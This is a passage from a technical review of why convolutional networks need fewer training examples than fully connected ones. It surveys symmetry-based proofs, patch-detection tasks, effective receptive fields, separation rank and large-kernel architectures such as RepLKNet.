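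High accuracy on ImageNet therefore shows that local evidence is enough for photographs taken and labelled in this way, but not that it is enough for recognising objects in general. Brendel and Bethge likewise argue that because local features suffice for this task, a network can do it without learning how the parts of an object fit together. They point out that five unconnected wheels would give a model that uses only local features more evidence for "bike" than a regular photograph of a bicycle. The score is also lenient, since the network gets five guesses and does not have to choose between similar breeds of dog.

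Brendel and Bethge suggest using BagNets to measure how much local evidence other tasks contain, because a BagNet's accuracy at each patch size is a lower bound on what evidence at that scale can achieve. High accuracy shows that a task has local evidence, but low accuracy does not rule it out, because a BagNet ignores where its patches are. An ordinary convolutional network can combine patches in stages and keep track of their arrangement. This can matter for a handwritten seven, for instance, whose pieces may not make a seven if they are rearranged.

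## How many training examples small kernels save

A fully connected network can compute anything a convolutional one can, so the case for small kernels depends on how many examples each needs to learn a label. Several groups have proved that these numbers differ, sometimes greatly, on artificial tasks. Because the tasks are simple enough to analyse exactly, the proofs also show which assumptions about the images produce the saving.

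### Why a proof has to fix the training method

*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient Than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) describes an obstacle to proving that convolutional networks need fewer training examples than fully connected ones. A training method could make a wide enough fully connected network imitate a convolutional one by setting the unneeded weights to zero and keeping the others equal across positions. The fully connected network would then need no more examples than the convolutional one, so a gap can appear only for particular training methods, such as gradient descent from random initial weights.

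Nobody can follow gradient descent through a large network in full detail, so Li and colleagues used a symmetry instead. Let $A$ be the weights of the first layer, and replace every image $x$ by $Ux$, where $U$ is a rotation in the space of all images. This does not mean turning the picture on its side. Each new pixel value is a weighted sum of all the old ones, chosen so that the distances between images stay the same. If the initial weights change from $A$ to $AU^{\mathsf T}$, the output of the first layer does not change:

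$$(AU^{\mathsf T})(Ux)=Ax$$

The later layers then receive the same values as before, so the network makes the same errors. A gradient step turns $A$ into $A-\eta\Delta$ in the original network and $AU^{\mathsf T}$ into $(A-\eta\Delta)U^{\mathsf T}$ in the rotated one, so the two networks still give the same outputs after every step. Independent Gaussian initial weights have the same distribution before and after a rotation. So, on average, the network learns the rotated images exactly as well as the originals.

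A learner with this property is equivariant under rotations. Reordering the pixels is a special case of rotation, so the property extends the observation by LeCun and colleagues that a fully connected network learns equally well from pixels in any fixed order. If such a network can learn a task, it must also be able to learn every rotated version of that task from the same number of examples, so it needs enough examples to identify the right one. Convolutional networks don't have this symmetry, because most rotations turn a small kernel into weights spread over the whole image.

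Suppose an image has $d$ pixels, all zero except one at a random position, which is +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that pixel. A convolutional network that sums the outputs of a one-pixel kernel has a single weight to learn, and one example is enough to determine that weight's sign. A rotation-equivariant learner can base its predictions only on the labels and the inner products between images. If it has seen fewer than $d/2$ examples, the nonzero pixel of a new image is at an unseen position at least half of the time. The new image's inner products with the training images are then all zero, so the learner can only guess. Its error rate is therefore at least a quarter. For grey images of 224×224 pixels, this bound holds until the learner has seen about 25,000 examples.

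The symmetry depends on the training method. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that scales the step for each weight separately, keeps the symmetry under reordering but not under other rotations. Li and colleagues prove a smaller gap for such methods, using a simple texture task. Each example is a row of $d$ pixels, all black except for two white ones, which are either adjacent or separated by one black pixel. The label records which arrangement the row has. A learner that is equivariant under reordering needs at least $d/10$ examples to bring its expected error down to a quarter, which is at least 100 examples for a row of 1,000 pixels. A two-layer convolutional network that fits nine training examples has a 99% chance of classifying every row correctly.

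### A pattern hidden in one of many patches

Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, separate the effects of locality and weight sharing with a task that looks more like vision. An image consists of $k$ patches of $d$ pixels each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a pattern, and the rest is noise:

$$x=y\,\mu_i+\sigma\varepsilon$$

Here $\mu_i$ is an image with the pattern in patch $i$ and zeros elsewhere, $\varepsilon$ is independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, and the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label depends on whether the pattern or its negative appears. The pattern is a unit vector that the network has to learn from examples.

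They compare three networks with one hidden layer of $k$ units. Each unit reads the whole image in the fully connected network and a single patch in the other two, and the convolutional network uses the same weights for every patch. Take a grey picture of 56×56 pixels, cut into 49 patches of 8×8, so that $k=49$ and $d=64$:

| Network | Examples needed | With $k=49$ and $d=64$ |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | at most about $k+d$ | 113 |
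| Locally connected | at least $kd$, at most $k(k+d)$ | 3,136 to 5,537 |
| Fully connected | at least $k^2d$ | 153,664 |

These figures leave out constants, logarithms and the noise variance $\sigma^2$, which multiplies every bound. They describe how the number of training examples needed grows with $k$ and $d$, but don't predict how many images a real network would need. The lower bounds apply to every training method with the right symmetry, while the upper bounds come from one version of gradient descent.

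The pattern can appear in $k$ places, so the fully connected network has to learn $k$ different images $\mu_i$. These are at right angles to each other, so learning 48 of them rules out only 48 of the 3,136 possible dimensions for the last one. Estimating a direction in a space of $kd$ dimensions takes a number of noisy examples proportional to $kd$. Only one training image in $k$ has the pattern in a given patch, so the total number of training images needed is proportional to $k\times kd$.

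In a locally connected network, each unit looks for the pattern only in its own patch, so it has $d$ weights to learn instead of $kd$. But only one image in $k$ helps a given unit, so the network needs $k\times d$ images in total. In a convolutional network, every image helps to train the same $d$ weights. Locality therefore removes the factor of $k$ due to searching the whole image, and weight sharing removes the factor of $k$ due to learning the same pattern $k$ times.

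By this reasoning, a convolutional network should need only about $d$ examples. Lahoti and colleagues attribute the extra $k$ to their analysis of gradient descent, though they suggest that efficient training may actually require it. Their method takes two steps. After the first, the kernel points only roughly towards the pattern. In the second, a threshold sets weak responses to zero, which removes most of the noise-only patches and lets the kernel align closely with the pattern.

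The proved gaps between neighbouring rows of the table are both about 28-fold, so locality and weight sharing reduce the number of training examples needed by about the same factor here. The lower bounds happen to equal the number of weights in the two networks, but this doesn't justify counting weights. The symmetry argument doesn't involve that number, and the bounds of Li and colleagues hold for fully connected networks of any width and depth.

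### Larger gaps

In their main result, Li and colleagues consider a task where the input is $2d$ independent Gaussian numbers and the label is whether the first or second half has the larger sum of squares. They prove that a rotation-equivariant learner needs on the order of $d^2$ training examples, while the number a convolutional network needs does not grow with $d$.

The proof relies on counting the rotated versions of the rule. A rotation in $d$ dimensions has $d(d-1)/2$ free angles, so the number of noticeably different versions is exponential in about $d^2/2$. Singling out one version takes on the order of $d^2$ bits, and each label provides at most one bit, so at least on the order of $d^2$ labels are needed. If the rule is linear, its rotated versions differ only in a single direction, which takes $d$ numbers to specify, so the argument gives a bound of order $d$ at most. This may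 help explain why Deza and colleagues found fully connected networks so good at estimating average colour, which is a linear function of the pixels.

Li and colleagues also trained networks to decide which of two colour channels of a 32×32 image has the larger sum of squares. The convolutional networks did consistently better, both on independent noise and on CIFAR-10 photographs. Every pixel counts equally towards this label, so no single region determines it. Small kernels can save examples even when the answer depends on the whole image, as long as it is a sum of local terms.

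*Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks* (Wang and Wu, 2024) extends this approach to convolutional, locally connected and fully connected networks. The input is $4d$ independent Gaussian numbers, grouped into neighbouring pairs, and each pair gives the difference of its two squares. The target is the product of two sums of these differences, one over each half of the input, scaled and limited in size. Ignoring smaller factors, a convolutional network needs at most $\log^2 d$ examples, a locally connected one about $d$, and a fully connected one at least $d^2$.

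The locally connected network starts with interchangeable weights for the two members of each pair, so it has to learn separately for each pair which square to subtract. With $2d$ pairs there are $2^{2d}$ possibilities, so it has to learn $2d$ bits. The convolutional network learns which square to subtract once for all pairs. Wang and Wu conclude that the number of examples needed depends on how many transformations of the input the learner treats alike.

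Lahoti and colleagues object that neither task resembles vision, where a pattern usually appears against an uninformative background and can move around. In both proofs, the lower bound for fully connected networks comes from interactions between two halves of the input. This is a reason to give more weight to the smaller gaps in the patch task.

### When the obstacle is computation

Sometimes the training examples contain enough information, but gradient descent cannot extract it in a reasonable time. In *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020) study labels that depend on $k$ consecutive bits of an $n$-bit input, always in the same place. They prove that a convolutional network can learn any such rule in polynomial time if $k$ is about $\log n$.

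With $n=1{,}024$ and $k=10$, a window can contain only 1,024 different patterns. A layer with enough random kernels has a detector for each pattern before training starts, so gradient descent mainly has to find the right output weights. This works even if the label is the parity of fair coin tosses, the kind of rule that a fully connected network failed to learn in the pair's earlier experiment. But this brute-force method quickly becomes impractical for larger windows, because even an 8×8 window of black and white pixels has $2^{64}$ possible patterns.

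A fully connected network has no initial bias toward consecutive bits. There are about $3.3\times10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 bits out of 1,024, and only 1,015 of them are consecutive. The parities of different sets of fair bits are uncorrelated, so a random unit can be noticeably correlated with only a few of these parities. Its initial gradient for the target parity is almost certainly close to zero, and training stalls unless the network is larger than any polynomial in $n$.

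The proof also holds for locally connected networks. Weight sharing gives no benefit because the relevant bits never move, so the whole advantage comes from locality. In an experiment with rows of handwritten digits, the label was the parity of the three middle digits. Convolutional and locally connected networks did well at every length, with the locally connected ones clearly better, while fully connected networks fell to chance accuracy with 19 digits. When the label depended on the first, middle and last digits instead, the fully connected network did much better than the other two on short rows, and all three did poorly on long ones.

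### How fast the error falls

Instead of asking how many examples it takes to reach a given error, one can ask how the error shrinks as examples are added. It often follows a power law,

$$\epsilon(P)\sim P^{-\beta}$$

where $P$ is the number of examples. For a general function of $d$ inputs, $\beta$ is about $1/d$, so halving the error takes $2^d$ times as many examples. This is the curse of dimensionality. Networks trained on ImageNet escape it, with $\beta$ between about 0.3 and 0.5, which means that halving the error takes only 4 to 10 times as many examples.

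Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, calculate $\beta$ for targets that add up a function of every patch of $t$ neighbouring inputs. Their learner uses patches of $s$ inputs and a method called kernel regression, which predicts labels from the similarity between new and old examples. ("Kernel" here means a measure of similarity, not a filter.) The method also describes very wide networks whose weights hardly change during training. If $s$ is at least $t$ and the target is not too smooth for the learner,

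$$\beta=\frac{\alpha_t}{s}$$

where $\alpha_t$ measures how smooth the target is. The size of the image does not appear.

A function of $s$ inputs is a sum of waves in $s$ dimensions, and the number of waves with frequencies up to $q$ grows as $q^s$. With $P$ examples, the learner can determine the waves up to a frequency of about $P^{1/s}$. The part of the target above frequency $q$ shrinks as $q^{-\alpha_t}$, so the remaining error is proportional to $P^{-\alpha_t/s}$. For $\alpha_t=1$, halving the error takes 8 times as many examples with three-pixel patches and 512 times as many with nine-pixel patches, such as 3×3 windows.

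Removing weight sharing leaves $\beta$ unchanged but multiplies the number of examples needed by the number of positions. Favero and colleagues therefore consider locality the main source of the advantage. This holds as the number of examples grows without limit, but for a 224×224 image, weight sharing reduces the number of examples needed by a factor in the tens of thousands, which can matter a great deal in practice.

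The learner's patch size determines the rate even when the target uses smaller patches, because this method cannot learn which inputs are irrelevant. If the learner's patches are too small, the error stops falling above zero. The formula relies on a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, although Favero and colleagues prove a similar result for a modified learner under an additional assumption. Their simulations matched the formula with only a few hundred examples. On CIFAR-10 photographs, smaller patches also made the error fall faster. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) reports that very wide convolutional networks can adapt to the spatial scale of a local target, which would make the exact window size less important.

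### The cost of a kernel that is too large

In practice, networks change their kernels during training and may learn to ignore irrelevant inputs. Mori and Weber (2026) analyse this case in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*. Each input has $P$ positions with $D$ features each, like the input to a deeper layer of a convolutional network with many feature maps. A fixed convolutional network, the teacher, labels the inputs, and a student network learns from a new example at every step.

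When the positions are independent, a student whose kernel matches the teacher's needs a number of examples proportional to $D$, while a student with a larger kernel needs on the order of $D\log D$. The larger kernel can reproduce the teacher's in several shifted places, and training first settles on a compromise that is symmetric under reversing the kernel. The random initial weights disturb this symmetry by only about $1/\sqrt{D}$. The disturbance grows exponentially, so training takes a time proportional to $\log D$ to leave the compromise. Mori and Weber found this by solving the equations of training numerically but have not proved it.

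A logarithm raises the number of training examples needed far less than the change of exponent in kernel regression does. One reason is that the student can learn to set the extra weights to zero. Another is that the number of positions in the model stays fixed as $D$ grows, so a larger kernel has only a constant multiple of the weights of a smaller one. The result therefore does not apply to a window that grows with the image.

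For independent positions, they also derive an exact result about weight sharing. The locally connected student follows the same course as the convolutional one but takes $P$ times as many steps, because a shared kernel receives gradient contributions from every position at once.

This relation no longer holds when the positions are correlated. If every pair of positions has correlation $c$ and the labels are noisy, the convolutional student ends up with the larger error at the same small learning rate (the size of the training steps). With six positions and $c=0.5$, the formula gives an error 3.2 times as large in a typical setting. A shared kernel makes the same mistake at every position, and when the inputs are correlated, these mistakes add up instead of partly cancelling.

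Using one learning rate for both students puts the convolutional one at a slight disadvantage, because it does better with smaller steps. When Mori and Weber chose the best constant rate for each student and each length of training, the locally connected student performed better after short training and the convolutional one after long training. Correlation can therefore shrink or reverse the advantage of weight sharing, depending on how long training lasts. The logarithmic penalty for large kernels remains. The model gives all pairs of positions the same correlation regardless of distance, and the case where correlation declines with distance is still open.

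### The saving does not need correlated pixels

Most of these results assume inputs in which neighbouring pixels are no more alike than distant ones:

| Source | Inputs | What determines the label |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, main result | independent Gaussian numbers | two sums of squares |
| Wang and Wu | independent Gaussian numbers | differences within neighbouring pairs |
| Lahoti and colleagues | independent noise and one pattern | the sign of the pattern |
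| Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, failure of fully connected networks | fair coin tosses | a block of consecutive bits |
| Favero and colleagues | independent uniform numbers | a sum over small patches |
| Mori and Weber, first part | independent positions | a sum over neighbouring positions |

In the patch task, the pattern itself causes a slight correlation between pixels. If it is spread evenly over 64 pixels and its total strength is four times the standard deviation of the noise, two pixels in the same patch have a correlation of about 0.005. The texture task of Li and colleagues is an exception, with a correlation of about 0.25 between neighbouring pixels, but this comes entirely from the white pair that determines the label. The saving in these proofs therefore comes from the label being local or a sum of local terms, and does not require the assumption that distant pixels are weakly correlated.

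Correlations between pixels could narrow the gap between the numbers of training examples that convolutional and fully connected networks need. Independent inputs with equal variances don't show which pixels are neighbours, so a fully connected network has to learn this from the labels. Le Roux and colleagues showed that the correlations in photographs reveal how the pixels are arranged. A fully connected network could in principle learn the arrangement from these correlations, but convolutional networks still did better on photographs in the colour-channel experiment.

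### A guarantee based on the patches

Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, trace an advantage of small windows to the inputs, without assuming anything about the labels. They start from the fact that gradient descent with step size $\eta$ cannot settle where the training error curves more sharply than about $2/\eta$. This limits the weights of the hidden units, and the limit is stricter for units that respond to more of the training patches. A network can therefore memorise its examples most easily with units that each respond to a single example.

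Images spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere are easy to separate from one another, so a fully connected network can have many such units, and the guarantee is no longer useful. A patch of $m$ pixels has only $m$ dimensions, and a unit that responds to one patch usually responds to many others. For patches much smaller than the image, Liang and colleagues prove that the gap between training and test error shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/6}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. This is slow, since halving the gap takes 64 times as many examples, but the rate does not get worse as images get larger. They get a similar result without weight sharing.

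The guarantee fails if single patches are easy to isolate. On CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues found that patches of the usual sizes are highly concentrated and hard to isolate. Correlation between neighbouring pixels probably contributes to this, because a patch whose pixels vary together has fewer ways to be unusual. Of these results, this finding comes closest to the 1998 suggestion by LeCun and colleagues that small patches are easier to learn because they come in only a few kinds.

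However, a small gap between training and test error does not help if the training error is high. The network in this proof averages its responses to separate patches, so it could not learn the two-corner rule. To perform well, it also needs labels that can be predicted from separate patches.

### How far the models resemble photographs

The patch task captures one important feature of photographs, that a cat is a cat wherever it appears. But its pattern is identical in every image, while real cats differ in size, pose and lighting. Each image also contains only one pattern, which fits exactly into one of the patches the network reads. Lahoti and colleagues leave images with several patterns, and the role of depth, to future work. Except for Wang and Wu's work and Favero's later results, the proofs about convolutional networks here concern shallow ones, so they do not cover how successive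 layers combine edges into parts and parts into objects.

Real backgrounds are also strongly correlated. Suppose the pattern is at a known position in a Gaussian background whose inverse covariance matrix is $Q$. The log odds of the two labels are then

$$\log\frac{P(y=+1\mid x)}{P(y=-1\mid x)}=2\sum_p (Q\mu)_p\,x_p$$

so the best detector has the weights $Q\mu$. With independent noise, these are proportional to the pattern itself. If the background has direct links only between adjacent pixels, the detector extends one pixel beyond the pattern, and an 8×8 pattern needs a 10×10 window. The extra pixels help to predict the background behind the pattern and subtract it. This is true even if the correlations in the background reach across the whole image.

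When distant pixels add little information about the background beyond what nearby ones provide, a detector for a local pattern can use only the nearby pixels. Pixel statistics therefore help justify small kernels, though not in the way usually claimed. In photographs this holds only approximately, because the direct links between distant pixels never quite vanish.

Backgrounds in photographs can also be informative, like the greenish one behind the tench in ImageNet, and many patches may provide evidence at once. This gives all three kinds of network more to learn from in each image than a single hidden pattern does. The effect on the ratios between the numbers of examples they need is unknown, so the 28-fold gaps in the patch task can't be used as estimates for real images.

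## How far apart two pixels can be and still be combined

Most of the proofs about sample complexity are for shallow networks that combine pixels more than one kernel's width apart only in a final sum. Deeper networks can combine them earlier, but a pixel inside a unit's receptive field can still have almost no influence on that unit.

### Counting paths through the layers

In a stack of 112 layers of 3×3 kernels with equal weights, no halving of resolution and no nonlinear function, a unit at the top has a receptive field 225 pixels wide. Each pixel in that field influences the unit through the paths of connections that lead from the unit down to the pixel. At every layer, a path moves one place left, one place right or neither, and also one place up, one place down or neither. Because the weights are equal, a pixel's influence is proportional to the number of paths that end at it.

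Along one axis there are $3^{112}$ paths, or about $2.7\times10^{53}$, and only one of them reaches the leftmost pixel. A path's endpoint is the sum of $L$ independent steps, each with variance 2/3, so the influence is roughly bell-shaped with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2L/3}$$

pixels. For 112 layers that is 8.6. Along each axis, about 95% of the influence comes from the central 35 of the 225 pixels, and a pixel 50 places from the centre has less than a ten-millionth of the central pixel's influence. Doubling the number of layers doubles the receptive field but widens the bell by only 41%.

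In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo and colleagues measure a pixel's influence by how much the unit's output changes when the pixel changes slightly, and they call the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. They show that for random weights with mean zero, the usual starting point for training, the variance of this influence has the same bell shape. In their simulations, the effective field grew as the number of layers to the power 0.56, close to the square root that the theory predicts.

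Some common design choices change the size of the effective field. When Luo and colleagues replaced three of 15 ordinary layers with layers that halve the grid, the field became much larger. Dilated convolutions, which leave gaps between the pixels that a kernel combines, had a similar effect. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, make the field smaller because a signal that follows one stays at the same position in the grid.

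Training widens the effective field. Luo and colleagues trained a network with skip connections and no halving of resolution on the 32×32 photographs of CIFAR-10, where it reached 89% accuracy. Its theoretical field was 74×74 pixels, more than twice the width of the image. Its effective field grew considerably during training but still did not fill the image. A second network, trained to label every pixel of street scenes, had a theoretical field of 505×505 pixels, and its effective field grew from about 100 to about 150 pixels across during training.

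They also tried starting with larger weights at the edges of each kernel than in the middle. This sped up training by 30% in a few cases, but not consistently. Even the most extreme version, which puts all the weight on the kernel's four corners, raises the standard deviation for 112 layers only from 8.6 to 10.6 pixels.

However, the bell shape describes typical weights, and other weights can produce a different shape. Suppose every kernel has a single nonzero weight, on the pixel to the right. Each layer then shifts the image by one place, and after 112 layers a unit depends only on the pixel 112 places away. A unit in a network of small kernels can therefore depend entirely on the edge of its receptive field, but training has to reach those weights from a starting point where the edge has little effect.

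### How much two regions can share

Reaching two distant regions is not the same as comparing them in detail. In *Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry*, Cohen and Shashua measure how intricately a function combines two groups of pixels. Write $a$ for the pixels in one group and $b$ for the rest. The separation rank of a function $h$ is the smallest number $R$ for which

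$$h(a,b)=\sum_{\nu=1}^{R} g_\nu(a)\,g'_\nu(b)$$

Each term multiplies one number computed from $a$ by one number computed from $b$. So the rank is roughly the number of separate quantities the function has to compute from each group and combine.

If black and white pixels have the values −1 and +1, the two-corner rule is the product of the corner pixels, so its separation rank between the top and bottom halves of the image is one. The other extreme is a function that outputs 1 if the right half of a 32×32 black and white image is an exact mirror image of the left, and 0 otherwise. Each half has 512 pixels, and the separation rank between them is $2^{512}$, because every possible left half needs its own term.

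A classifier's output can have rank one and still depend on both groups of pixels, as the two-corner rule depends on both corners. Cohen and Shashua's statement that a function of rank one models no interaction between the groups is therefore misleading for classifiers, though it is right for a probability density, where rank one means independence.

The analysis covers convolutional arithmetic circuits. Their pooling steps, which merge neighbouring units and so shrink the grid, multiply the values in each window instead of taking the largest. With 2×2 windows that don't overlap, the top and bottom halves of an image are first combined in the last pooling step. Just before that step, each channel has one number for each quadrant. The step multiplies the four numbers in each channel, and the output is a weighted sum of these products. The separation rank between the two halves is therefore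 at most the number of channels in the last hidden layer, for example 128.

If the pixels are split into two groups like the squares of a checkerboard, every 2×2 window contains pixels from both groups. The groups therefore interact in the first pooling step, in all 256 windows of a 32×32 image. With at least two features per pixel and at least two channels, the separation rank is at least $2^{256}$ for almost every choice of weights. A network with one hidden layer lacks this bias towards some splits over others, because its separation rank is at most its number of channels however the pixels are split.

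### Pooling mirror images together

The preference for neighbouring pixels that Cohen and Shashua described comes from the pooling windows, so changing the windows should change the preference. To test this, they generated 32×32 black and white pictures of irregular blobs with holes, and defined two tasks. The first was to tell whether a blob is nearly free of gaps, which depends on neighbouring pixels. The second was to tell whether it is nearly symmetric from left to right. For each task they used the 40% of pictures that scored highest and the 40% that scored lowest, with 20,000 pictures for training and 4,000 for testing.

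The experiments compared ordinary square pooling with "mirror" pooling, which merges each unit with its reflections across the picture. Square pooling was clearly better at detecting gaps, and mirror pooling at detecting symmetry. The same pattern appeared in networks with ordinary nonlinear functions and average or maximum pooling, which the theorem does not cover. A shallow arithmetic circuit with up to 4,096 channels reached about 62% accuracy on gaps and 77% on symmetry, less than the deep circuits achieved with either kind of pooling.

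In Cohen and Shashua's experiment, the better pooling pattern changed with the label, even though the images for both tasks came from the same collection and had the same pixel correlations. This supports the conclusion that the better pattern depends on the task, whereas Cohen and Shashua conclude that square windows suit natural images because nearby pixels are more correlated than distant ones.

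### A condition on the data

Alexander, De La Vega and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?*, bring the data into this theory. They use "locally connected" for any network that combines neighbouring inputs first, whether or not it shares weights. For black and white images with labels +1 and −1, imagine a table with an entry for every possible image, equal to the probability that the image occurs with label +1 minus the probability that it occurs with label −1. Choose a block of pixels, and arrange the table as a matrix with a row for each pattern inside the block and a column for each pattern outside it. If $\sigma_d$ are the singular values of this matrix, the entanglement between the block and the rest is

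$$-\sum_d \rho_d\ln\rho_d,\qquad \rho_d=\frac{\sigma_d^2}{\sum_{d'}\sigma_{d'}^2}$$

Entanglement takes its name and formula from quantum physics. It is zero if the table is the product of a function of the block and a function of the rest, and it grows as more such products of similar weight are needed to write the table as a sum. It is a graded form of separation rank, applied to the data instead of the network.

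The relevant blocks are the quadrants of the image, the quadrants of those quadrants, and so on down to single pixels. Alexander and colleagues prove that a tree-shaped network with $R$ channels can match the table closely only if the entanglement of each of these blocks is not much larger than $\ln R$. They also prove that sufficiently low entanglement guarantees a close match.

They present this as a necessary and sufficient condition, but the two thresholds are far apart. For 1,024 pixels, 1,000 channels and a permitted mismatch of 0.1, the guarantee requires an entanglement below about 0.000008, while the impossibility result starts somewhere above 6.9. Neither result covers the values in between. Alexander and colleagues show that the lower threshold must approach zero as the permitted mismatch does, unless one knows more about the data.

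A rule can also have low entanglement without there being local evidence for the label. For random pixels, the two-corner rule has zero entanglement for every block, so it fully meets the condition, but no small window gives any information about the label. The condition concerns which rules a network can represent and does not determine how many examples the network needs to learn them.

High entanglement does not always prevent accurate classification, either. Suppose half of the 32×32 images are random, the other half have a random left side mirrored exactly on the right, and the task is to tell the two kinds apart. The entanglement of the top left quadrant is about 177, far too high for 1,000 channels. Yet checking ten pairs of mirrored pixels labels 99.95% of the images correctly, and a score that does so needs only eleven products. This is consistent with the theorem because the theorem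 limits the size of the network's output and concerns how closely that output matches the whole table, not how often its sign is right.

Alexander and colleagues swapped the positions of randomly chosen inputs, making the same swaps in every example. As they made more swaps, entanglement rose and accuracy fell, both for spoken words and for a two-class version of CIFAR-10. The swaps, like the scrambling in Deza and colleagues' experiments, disrupt the local evidence for the label as well as the correlations between neighbours.

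They then tried to undo the damage by rearranging the inputs. Minimising entanglement directly takes too much computation, so they used ordinary correlation instead, repeatedly dividing the inputs into equal-sized groups with as little correlation between them as possible. The table shows the accuracy of convolutional networks on inputs in arbitrary order and after this rearrangement.

| Data | Arbitrary order | Rearranged |
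|---|---|---|
| Spoken words, 2,048 inputs | 5.5% | 18.0% |
| Spoken words, 50,000 inputs | 15.0% | 65.6% |
| DNA sequences | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 35.1% | 38.2% |

The method never uses the labels, so these gains are evidence that correlation between inputs is a useful guide to which inputs a network should combine first. But the gain for photographs is small, and for the shorter recordings the original order gave 59.8%. Alexander and colleagues suspect that the theory leaves out something important, such as the benefit of recognising the same pattern in different places. That seems likely, because the method puts related inputs in the same group but doesn't give different groups matching layouts, so sharing a kernel across groups helps little.

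### Picking out a few distant pixels

Wang and Wu prove that small kernels can combine distant pixels very efficiently if only a few pixels are involved. For example, if a kernel is two inputs wide and moves two places at a time, each layer halves a row of eight inputs. To select the fourth input, the first layer uses the weights (0, 1), which keep the second member of each pair and leave inputs 2, 4, 6 and 8. The second layer uses the same weights and leaves inputs 4 and 8. The third uses (1, 0) and leaves input 4.

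To select one input from a row of $d$, the network needs $\log_2 d$ layers. Each layer has only two weights because weight sharing applies the same choice to every pair. The input's position, written in binary, determines the weights. Selecting $k$ inputs takes $k$ channels and on the order of $k^2\log d$ weights in total. For two inputs out of 65,536, the number of pixels in a 256×256 image, 16 layers and 124 weights are enough. The effective receptive field is then just those two pixels, which can be at opposite ends of the row.

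Without the halvings, the network would need almost as many layers as there are inputs to relate the first to the last.

Wang and Wu also show that the number of training examples needed to learn a suitably regular function of a few inputs grows only as $\log^2 d$, apart from smaller factors, wherever those inputs are. Any method needs at least order $\log d$ examples. Their guarantee applies to the network that best balances training error against the size of the weights, and gradient descent might not find that network. In an experiment with 4,096 inputs and 400 examples, they trained a six-layer convolutional network with Adam and no penalty on the weights. It learned both a short-range and a long-range target, while a small fully connected network and linear regression fitted the examples but failed on new ones.

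This is encouraging but does not cover every rule of this kind, because networks of every type did poorly on Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's task of computing the parity of three widely separated digits in long rows.

The results of Wang and Wu and of Cohen and Shashua are compatible because they concern different amounts of information. A deep network with small kernels can carry a few values from distant places to the layer where they meet, and greater distance requires only a few more layers. Comparing two large regions pixel by pixel requires far more values to arrive together, and the number of channels limits how many can do so. Other tasks, such as tracing a path across the image, need many intermediate steps. For all of these tasks, training usually begins with weights that strongly favour the centre of the receptive field. Small kernels therefore allow long-range dependence, but they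 make it harder to learn and sometimes require a larger network to represent it.

### What larger kernels gain

A designer can also bring distant pixels together sooner by using larger kernels. For $L$ layers of $k\times k$ kernels with equal weights, the standard deviation of the influence is

$$\sqrt{\frac{L\,(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

The spread of the effective receptive field grows almost in proportion to kernel width, but only with the square root of the number of layers. A single 31×31 layer gives a spread of 8.9 pixels, slightly more than 112 layers of 3×3 give.

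In *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built RepLKNet, a network with kernels of that size, to match the long reach of vision transformers. They found that going from 101 to 152 layers in a standard small-kernel network barely widened the effective receptive field, while large kernels widened it greatly.

A 31×31 kernel has 107 times as many weights as a 3×3 one. Ding and colleagues avoided most of this increase with depthwise convolution, which applies one kernel to each feature map separately and leaves 1×1 kernels to mix the maps. Enlarging the kernels in the network's four stages from 3×3 to between 13×13 and 31×31 added only 10.4% to the number of weights and 18.6% to the computation. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 0.96 percentage points. On ADE20K, where the network labels every pixel of a scene, the average overlap between predicted and true regions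 rose by 3.12 points.

Enlarging the kernels of MobileNet V2, a small network for mobile devices, produced the same difference between tasks. Cityscapes is a collection of street scenes with a label for every pixel, scored like ADE20K.

| Kernels | ImageNet accuracy | Cityscapes overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 71.76% | 72.31% |
| 9×9 | 72.67% | 76.11% |
| 13×13 | 72.53% | 75.67% |
| 9×9 with a parallel 3×3 | 73.09% | 76.30% |
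| 13×13 with a parallel 3×3 | 73.24% | 76.60% |

ImageNet classification probably gains less from combining distant pixels because small patches contain most of the evidence for its labels, as Brendel and Bethge found. But a network that labels individual pixels often needs the surrounding context to tell whether a pixel on a grey surface is road or wall.

The parallel 3×3 kernels in the last two rows act as an inductive bias. They can be merged into the large kernels after training, so they don't let the network compute anything new. A 13×13 kernel can do everything a 9×9 kernel can, yet it did worse than the 9×9 kernel when trained without a 3×3 kernel beside it. The small kernel makes good local features easier to learn. When Ding and colleagues pretrained on 73 million images, they could leave it out without hurting performance, as one would expect of a bias that replaces data.

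Large kernels also depend on skip connections. Without them, replacing 3×3 kernels with 13×13 ones in MobileNet V2 lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 68.67% to 53.98%. Ding and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of capturing local detail, which skip connections help to preserve.

Labeling every pixel in an image doesn't always require information from distant pixels. *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation* (2026) reports experiments with networks that outline blood vessels in microscope and retinal images. Performance improved with average kernel size only up to about 3. Beyond that, the effective receptive field largely stopped growing, even though it was still smaller than the theoretical one.

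### Very large kernels and their cost

Later designs went beyond 31×31 but used fewer independent weights than a full kernel of the same size. SLaK, for example, replaced a 51×51 kernel with two strips, 51×5 and 5×51. *PeLK* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2024) compares such strips with full 51×51 kernels in otherwise similar networks. The full kernels were better by 0.1 to 0.3 points on ImageNet and by 0.4 to 0.5 on ADE20K.

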